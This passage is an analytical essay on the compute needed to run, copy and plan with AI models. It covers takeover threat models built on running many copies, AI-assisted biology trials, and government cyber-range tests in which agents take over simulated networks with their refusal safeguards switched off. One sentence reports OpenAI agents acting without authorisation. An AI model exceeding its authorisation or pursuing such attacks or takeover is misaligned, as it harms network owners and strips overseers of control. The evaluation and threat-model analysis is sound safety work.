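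Each token takes 4×10^10 FLOP. The card's peak is about 1.05×10^14 FLOP/s, so the arithmetic takes 0.4 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes 6 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 166 tokens per second. By the end of an 8,000-token text, the card also has to read the full cache for every token, which lowers the limit to about 100 tokens per second. Real software runs somewhat slower.

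A desktop computer without such a card can still run the model if it has enough ordinary memory, but that memory delivers only about 80 GB per second, which limits it to about 7 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model can run much faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, so the same desktop could in principle produce about 40 tokens per second.

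### A trillion parameters

At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which would fill sixteen RTX 5090s before allowing for any cache. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators is more practical. Each accelerator has 180 GB of memory and reads 8 terabytes per second, for a total of 1,440 GB and 64 terabytes per second. For a single user, the server reads only the active parameters, or 16 GB per token.

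| | 20 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 | Kimi K2.6 on eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 32 billion |
| Memory for the parameters | 10.8 GB | 500 GB |
| Memory of the machine | 32 GB | 1,440 GB |
| Arithmetic per token | 4×10^10 FLOP | 6.4×10^10 FLOP |
| Speed limit from arithmetic | 2,600 tokens/s | 1.1 million tokens/s |
| Speed limit from memory, one user | 166 tokens/s | 4,000 tokens/s |

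The server won't get near 4,000 tokens per second, because its chips have to exchange results at every layer, and each exchange takes time even when it carries little data. Epoch AI fitted its model to measured runs and found a delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would cap the speed at 200 tokens per second. Specialised software can cut these delays. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens per second for one user on a B200 server running GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters.

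Accelerators like these cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Few households could afford the server, but many companies and universities could, and cloud providers rent out such machines.

The 300 GHz machine can also run Kimi K2.6, which scores about as well as GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025. Server processors with about a hundred cores can read roughly 460 GB per second from main memory, which can hold a terabyte or more. The machine's arithmetic would allow about 150 tokens per second, but it has to read 16 GB from memory for each token, which limits it to about 29. In practice it might reach half that. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the previous version with the same design, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, which would have taken this machine 18,000 years.

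### What small machines run now

The smallest useful models need very little computing power. According to the forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 runs on almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs about 16 GB. The investor Tunguz writes that Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. He bases this on a single test of short programming problems, so the comparison may not hold for other work.

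The AI Bench (2026), an anonymous buyers' guide, describes a high-end home computer that costs $8,500 and has two RTX 5090 graphics cards. It runs a model of 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, at what the guide describes as a comfortable speed. This is plausible, but at 4 bits each the parameters alone would take up at least 61 of the two cards' 64 GB, so some of the model probably has to be stored in the computer's ordinary memory.

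In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the performance of the best models. It assumed 4-bit parameters and 8,000 tokens of text, which limits a model to about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. It then compared the best models within those limits with the best models of any size.

| Test | Average lag |
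|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science questions in December 2024. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%.

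Small models have kept improving since then. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 gaming card will match GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months. This is slower than Epoch's lag would suggest. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as GPT-5.4 did in March 2026, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would bring that level to a gaming card by March 2027 at the latest.

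For someone with a server instead of a gaming card, the lag of open-weight models of any size is more relevant. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch generously counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer clearly worse. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

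More recent measurements of particular skills give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (September 2026) and 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities (October 2026).

### What the lags leave out

These lags are measured on benchmarks, and developers of open models seem to tune their models more closely to public benchmarks than developers of closed models do. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It has the same worry about small models, and such tuning probably helps explain why their lag is longest on LM Arena, where people ask whatever they like. Some evidence from actual use points the other way. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of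 the programming and multi-step tasks that people pay closed models for.

The comparison also includes only models that companies have released and others have tested. Companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the gap to the best existing model may be larger.

A lag in months doesn't measure how much work a machine can do, either. A gaming card may give answers as good as those of last year's best model, but only to one user at a time and for fairly short texts. Models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI calculates that the cache then grows to about 16 GB, half of the RTX 5090's memory. On the other hand, Epoch left out models too big for the card's own memory, some of which would run on it slowly with the rest of their parameters in ordinary memory.

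I expect none of this to change the estimate by more than a year or two, so home computers would still be far more capable than the gigahertz claim assumes.

### How many copies the training hardware can run

A company that has just trained a model owns or rents far more hardware than the minimum needed to run one copy, and it can use that hardware to run more copies of the model.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it. On the figures from Cotra's framework, the 10^30 FLOP needed to train a human-level AI would also run 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies earn money to rent more hardware.

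In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a new person needs decades of upbringing and education, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has one. They therefore expect a million copies to be running soon after AI becomes capable enough for a million copies to take over the world. They guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

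The sum is easy to redo for current models:

copies running for a year = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per copy per year)

A copy that produces 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest speed users accept, produces 1.1 billion tokens in a year. The computation used to train Kimi K2.5 could generate 9×10^13 tokens, enough to run 82,000 copies for a year. For closed models, the FLOP per token is a guess. Using Erdil's range of 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, the estimated 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 could run 450,000 to 4.5 million copies for a year. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6×10^25 FLOP, which could run 60,000 to 600,000 copies for a year. Yudkowsky and Soares' guess is therefore at least the right order of magnitude.

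These numbers are far below 300 million, mainly because the training run Karnofsky assumes is 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's. His conclusion depends on human-level AI needing that much computing power to train. If a much smaller run were enough, the first such AI would arrive sooner but with fewer copies.

The sum also leaves out memory, which can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Copies on the same machine can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own cache. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.5 GB of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, so a thousand copies working on texts of that length would need 4.5 terabytes, nine times as much as the parameters take up.

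Epoch estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 such chips could run about 17 million copies of the model at 35 tokens per second each with the shorter prompts, and about 420,000 with the longer ones. Part of the drop comes from processing each long prompt from scratch. An operator can avoid this by keeping the cache between requests, but this requires more memory.

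The lower figure is probably the better guide to copies that do sustained work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long tasks with many steps now make up most of the traffic that AI companies serve. But hardware is improving quickly for this kind of use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for it grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. These figures are modelled, and the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) mentions a check with Kimi K3 in which the newest chips reached only about half the predicted speed.

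The other objection is that a large number of copies doesn't necessarily work as an organisation. Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate and says in a footnote that he doesn't go into how. Copies of one model can easily exchange messages, but they are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking a plan may catch few errors that ten would miss. Some work can't be divided among copies because each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets of AIs don't all work together, and they put little weight on comparing the copies to a human population because they don't expect an AI instance to be much like a person.

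The argument also applies only to someone who controls hardware on that scale. A single server with eight B200s would have enough memory for about 200 copies of Kimi K2.6 working on 128,000-token texts, and the model wouldn't fit on one RTX 5090.

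## What planning adds to the cost

A model that has learned from the web can describe how airports, banks and power stations work, but to plan with that knowledge it has to choose a series of actions, predict what each will lead to, and change course when a prediction turns out wrong. Most of the computation needed to acquire the knowledge happens once, during training, but every new plan requires additional computation.

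How much computing power planning adds depends on the method. A planner can check every possible series of actions, simulate the consequences in physical detail, or rely on learned judgement and correct its mistakes as it goes. The computing power these methods need grows at very different rates, so an estimate for planning means little without a stated method.

### Checking every option

A van driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4×10^18 different orders. Adding up the distances for one order takes about 20 FLOP, so checking all of them takes about 5×10^19 FLOP. At its peak of 10^13 FLOP/s, the 300 GHz machine would take 56 days to check every order for 20 deliveries and 1.2 million years for 25.

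More generally, a planner with the same number of options at every step has

possible plans = options ^ steps

With ten options per step, each extra step makes the search take ten times as much computation, so a computer ten times as fast can plan only one step further ahead in the same time. A plan with 32 steps has 10^32 possible versions. If planning meant checking them all, hundreds of gigahertz would be far too little, and so would all the computers in the world.

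Delivery companies plan their routes without checking every possible one. A well-known quick method guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the best one, and many programs usually do much better. The best route can sometimes be found too. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points by proving that whole groups of routes could not include it.

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the theory's results are little help in predicting what an AI or a person can do in practice. They mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem exactly, including the worst cases, while a planner usually needs only a good answer to one particular case.

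### Simulating the physics

A computational physicist has written an essay about the limits of simulation and what they mean for an AI that plans a takeover. The essay's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, anyone can calculate it from one known equation. In practice, the electrons all repel each other, so an exact calculation has to keep track of every combination of positions they could be in:

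numbers to store = points per dimension ^ (3 × electrons)

The smallest unit of a salt crystal has 28 electrons. With only ten points along each of the three dimensions for each electron, the computer would have to store 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. One common method treats each electron as if the others formed an even cloud around it, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of a more accurate method, called GW, grows with the fourth power. In the essay's hypothetical example, the simpler method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer that is slightly more powerful than the 300 GHz machine.

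| Electrons | Simpler method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators could finish the 19,000-year calculation in about two days if the calculation ran as efficiently on the cluster. But the same cluster would need about 60 years for a calculation with 100,000 electrons, and a grain of table salt has around 10^18 atoms.

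The results are also inexact. The simpler method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The full version of GW is sometimes almost perfect, but its error is 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. According to the essay, no current method can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material, however long the computer runs.

A planner may also lack information that no calculation can supply. Someone who doesn't know what impurities a particular block of silicon contains couldn't calculate its band gap, even by solving the equation perfectly. The essay's other example is an AI that has to guess an employee's password on the first try after a week of conversation. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat, the conversation contains almost no evidence about the password.

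The author argues from this that an ambitious planner has to experiment, which takes time and can go wrong or attract attention. The author applies this argument to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI secretly invents a new technology that works almost immediately. The author estimates a more than 99% chance that at least one step of that scenario is beyond practical calculation, but calls the judgements about individual steps guesses. The author adds that the analysis doesn't rule out a takeover by other means.

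### Planning without exact answers

Several readers replied that people plan successfully without exact simulations. One said that Magnus Carlsen doesn't play mathematically perfect chess but would still beat almost anyone. Engineers also allow a safety margin for what they can't calculate.

Another reader pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Using physics to calculate how a protein folds takes an enormous amount of computing power. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures instead, and did far better than earlier methods. The essay's author answered that AlphaFold is about 90% accurate, not 99.9%, and that success with one problem doesn't show that others have a similar shortcut. Another commenter added that AlphaFold relies partly on comparisons between proteins that evolved naturally, so it may do worse on artificial ones.

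The two sides disagree less than it seems. The essay is convincing about plans that depend on an entirely new technology working the first time. It is much less convincing about plans that use existing technology, because other people have already done the experiments and published the results. The essay will therefore be more reassuring to readers who think a dangerous plan would need new technology.

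Neither position supports the gigahertz claim. If even the largest cluster can't run an exact simulation, a planner using that cluster also has to approximate and experiment. A larger cluster can make better approximations and consider more candidates before each experiment, which may save a lot of time. But the essay's argument gives no minimum number of FLOP/s needed for planning.

### Trial and feedback

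Today's AI agents plan mostly by learned judgement and feedback. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model may then write out some reasoning before choosing the next action.

Feedback changes how quickly the computation needed for planning grows as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. If the planner learns only at the end whether the whole plan worked, it will need an average of 2^32, or about 4 billion, attempts at the plan. It will need an average of 64 attempts at single steps if it can see the result of each step and repeat the ones that fail.

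Learned judgement helps by making each attempt at a step more likely to succeed. If every step works 95% of the time, a planner without feedback completes all 32 steps 19% of the time. A planner with feedback needs about 34 single-step attempts on average, just above the minimum of 32.

Real tasks are messier, because some mistakes can't be undone and a step sometimes seems to have worked when it hasn't. Still, the example shows why an agent can have enough computing power for long plans even though the number of possible plans is enormous.

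### A test with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has measured this on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to take control of all of it. The model starts each attempt with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from 14 hours in its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

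That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed all 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Allowing 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and this gain required no special skill from the person running the test.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

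In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 out of 10 attempts, while the best publicly released closed models succeeded in 6 and 7 out of 10.

| Model | Results reported | Attempts solved | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
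| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so the true difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be smaller than the difference in the table. The rise since 2024 is much too large to be due to chance.

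The network was also an easy target. AISI had built in a route through it, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But in December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

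The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run on the same task took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

These results need some caution too. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models still had to find their own route through an unfamiliar system, and they did it within a token budget that many people could afford.

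### Longer tasks take more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model used to complete a task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 programming tasks, the number of tokens grew with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore requires about 5 to 10 times as many tokens from an agent, a much smaller increase than exhaustive search would require.

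AISI also roughly estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a human a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These estimates rise faster than AISI's own fitted curve, so they are only loose guides. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens rather than billions. But one model used up to a billion tokens on a test that involved rebuilding existing software, which would take an engineer weeks.

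Other studies describe the same kind of data in terms that sound more pessimistic. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues start from the observation that the average success rate over many tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so steady progress seems to require exponentially growing budgets.

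Jorgensen and colleagues find that a model tends to start solving any one task within a fairly narrow range of budgets. When a test contains tasks of many different lengths, the average success rate rises gradually with the budget, because a larger budget lets the model solve longer tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a similar distinction. An agent that uses more tokens on a bigger job is often just doing more work, as a person would, and its cost stays at about the same fraction of the human cost. Eventually additional tokens help less and less, but more capable models can work on longer tasks before this happens.

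A fixed token limit can make a model look much weaker than it is. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task could be, measured by the time it takes an expert, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Claims that AI can't do some long task are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the testers allowed.

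Extra tokens can also make up for some missing training. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the computation matched a larger one on graduate-level science questions by using about 14 times as many tokens. Beyond some point, though, a given model stops improving however long it runs.

### The cost of a long plan

Take an agent that uses 10^8 tokens, the full budget for The Last Ones, on a model with 10^11 active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this takes

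2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2×10^19 FLOP

An RTX 4090 gaming card has a peak of about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. At a tenth of that rate, it would finish the arithmetic in 2.4 million seconds, or about a month. The model takes up at least 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it wouldn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, but several cards could hold it together. A single modern accelerator that sustains 4×10^14 FLOP/s would need about 14 hours for the same arithmetic.

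The estimate leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to each other. It is also too optimistic for the text the agent writes, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the agent can generate it.

Failed attempts add to the computing power needed. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, each success takes an average of about 3.3 full runs, or 7×10^19 FLOP. If it succeeds in 1 of 10, the average rises to 2×10^20 FLOP. Both are tiny compared with the 9×10^24 FLOP it takes to train such a model, which is enough for 450,000 full runs.

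Renting the computing power is cheap as well. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. None of those three models could complete The Last Ones, a task on which model quality mattered far more than token price.

An agent doesn't need its own hardware either, since it runs on whatever its operator provides. In July 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation while running on the company's own computers.

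### Where more computing helps little

The network tests suit an AI agent very well because everything happens on a computer and the agent can see the result of each attempt within seconds. AISI found that extra tokens help most under such conditions and do little where feedback is weak or missing. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

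Work in the physical world has further obstacles, because someone has to handle the equipment and wait for results. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete biology tasks that model part of a virology project. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

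Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected 40% of the language-model group and 19% of the internet group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

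Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants who used them got further in 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Among them, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

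The trial is therefore weak evidence that language models don't help novices in a laboratory, and it doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The participants were also still learning to use the models, with only four hours of training. Because the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, the trial didn't measure how hard it is to set one up.

The study is more informative about what held the participants back. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. On a model with 10^11 active parameters, that takes 2.8×10^17 FLOP, which the gaming card could do in about nine hours at a tenth of its peak speed. Heavier use didn't clearly predict success in the cell task, the only one with enough successes for the researchers to check. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble noticing. Much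 of the remaining difficulty was manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

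## Estimates of the human brain's computing power

The computing estimates so far are for existing programs, and people dispute whether any of those programs matches a person across most cognitive work. The human brain can do that work, so one way to estimate how much computing power general intelligence needs is to estimate how much would match the brain. The most detailed attempt, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), draws on four methods and consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, which gives some idea of how little is known about how the brain processes information.

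### What a brain estimate can show

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need only half as many. If the existing bridge is steel, the builder has to work out how many bricks would serve the same function as the steel.

As far as anyone knows, the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so no single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to it. Estimates can only give amounts of computing power that would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks. The 2014 commenter therefore can't infer a 10-petaflop AI from a 10-petaflop brain, even if the figure for the brain is right.

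For some tasks, the computing power that is enough to match the brain may be close to the minimum necessary. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expects that for at least a few tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

"Enough" also assumes that the machine has sufficient memory and bandwidth, and that somebody has already produced the software.

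### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

AI Impacts' survey page *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s and warns that some of the figures don't look credible. Much of the spread arises because the people making the estimates wanted computers to do different things.

Most of the highest figures are for copying the brain's inner workings. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "emulation" to mean scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Software that runs old console games on a modern computer is also an emulation. It reproduces the contents of the old machine's memory and what the processor did to them, but not the currents in its circuits. Someone who only wanted to play the same game could write a new program that works differently inside,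 and it might run on a much slower machine.

The builders of a brain emulation wouldn't need to understand why the brain works. They would need a list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. In return, the computer has to calculate everything at the chosen level of detail, whether or not it matters for thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost at many levels, and these three are the ones that participants at their 2007 workshop in Oxford found most plausible:

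| Level of emulation | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | the electrical state of each neuron's membrane and its ion channels | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells | 10^25 |

Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 estimate seems inconsistent with the method behind the other figures. A model with 10^15 parts that uses 10 FLOP on each part a thousand times per second would need 10^19 FLOP/s.

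The computing power needed to emulate a system can depend more on the system's physics than on how much useful computation it does. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' survey gives an example. Simulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand smaller ones around them in real time takes a very powerful computer, whereas a cheap chip from the early 2000s can emulate the Z80, a 3.5 MHz processor that does far more meaningful computation than the molecules.

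According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that simulating a brain in real time would take about a million processors running at 384 GHz each. That total is a million times larger than the informal gigahertz claim, and nothing links the two figures.

For now, emulation is limited more by what researchers can measure than by computing power. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers can't measure enough of what the cells do. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) survey the field and report substantial advances since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running emulations. They still define emulation as matching the brain's internal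 dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", which leaves open how much detail is required, and that choice changes the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude.

### The synapse calculation

Most estimates start from the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre that branches and ends at thousands of synapses with other neurons. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes as the brain learns.

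Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model these signals well enough to reproduce what the brain can do. For the synapses, the sum is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. The count is uncertain partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

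Older and newer estimates differ most in the spike rate they use. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate on average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex fire about 0.16 times per second on average, or 0.94 times if he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Recordings may suggest higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

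The simplest model of a spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. Eight-bit numbers would probably be precise enough for this. A more detailed model also includes how the spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that this model takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his upper figure to allow for other complications.

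With these inputs the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The table shows what happens as the choices change.

| Synapses | Events per second at each | FLOP per event | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |
| 10^15 | 10 | 100 | 10^18 |
| 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 |
| 10^15 | 1,000 | 1 | 10^18 |

The row with 200 events per second is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate. He multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In a later book, he based a similar calculation on the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset, which would make 200 per second a connection's maximum rate, not its average. With Carlsmith's spike rates, the same 100 trillion connections would need only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

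In the last row, the computer updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, as some brain simulations do. But if a spike arrives only once every one to ten seconds, at least 999 of every 1,000 updates have no spike to process. Skipping those updates reduces the computation by a factor of at least 1,000, provided that nothing else important changes at the synapse between spikes.

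### How complicated one neuron is

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem negligible, but many models recalculate the state of each neuron a thousand or more times per second. Carlsmith compares several models, scaled up to 10^11 neurons:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP and time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
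| The simple unit used in artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed neuron model | 10^7 per millisecond | about 10^21 |
| The detailed neuron model itself | perhaps 10^10 per millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

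The deep network, from 2020 work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, is the most interesting evidence for a high figure. They needed a network with seven layers to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come mostly from that receptor.

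But a smaller network might do the same job, as Beniaguev's group acknowledged, and the brain may not depend on such precise timing. More importantly, a system can take far more computation to predict than it can perform. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's group proposed a better test, in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task that such a network can do, like reading handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain would look much more plausible.

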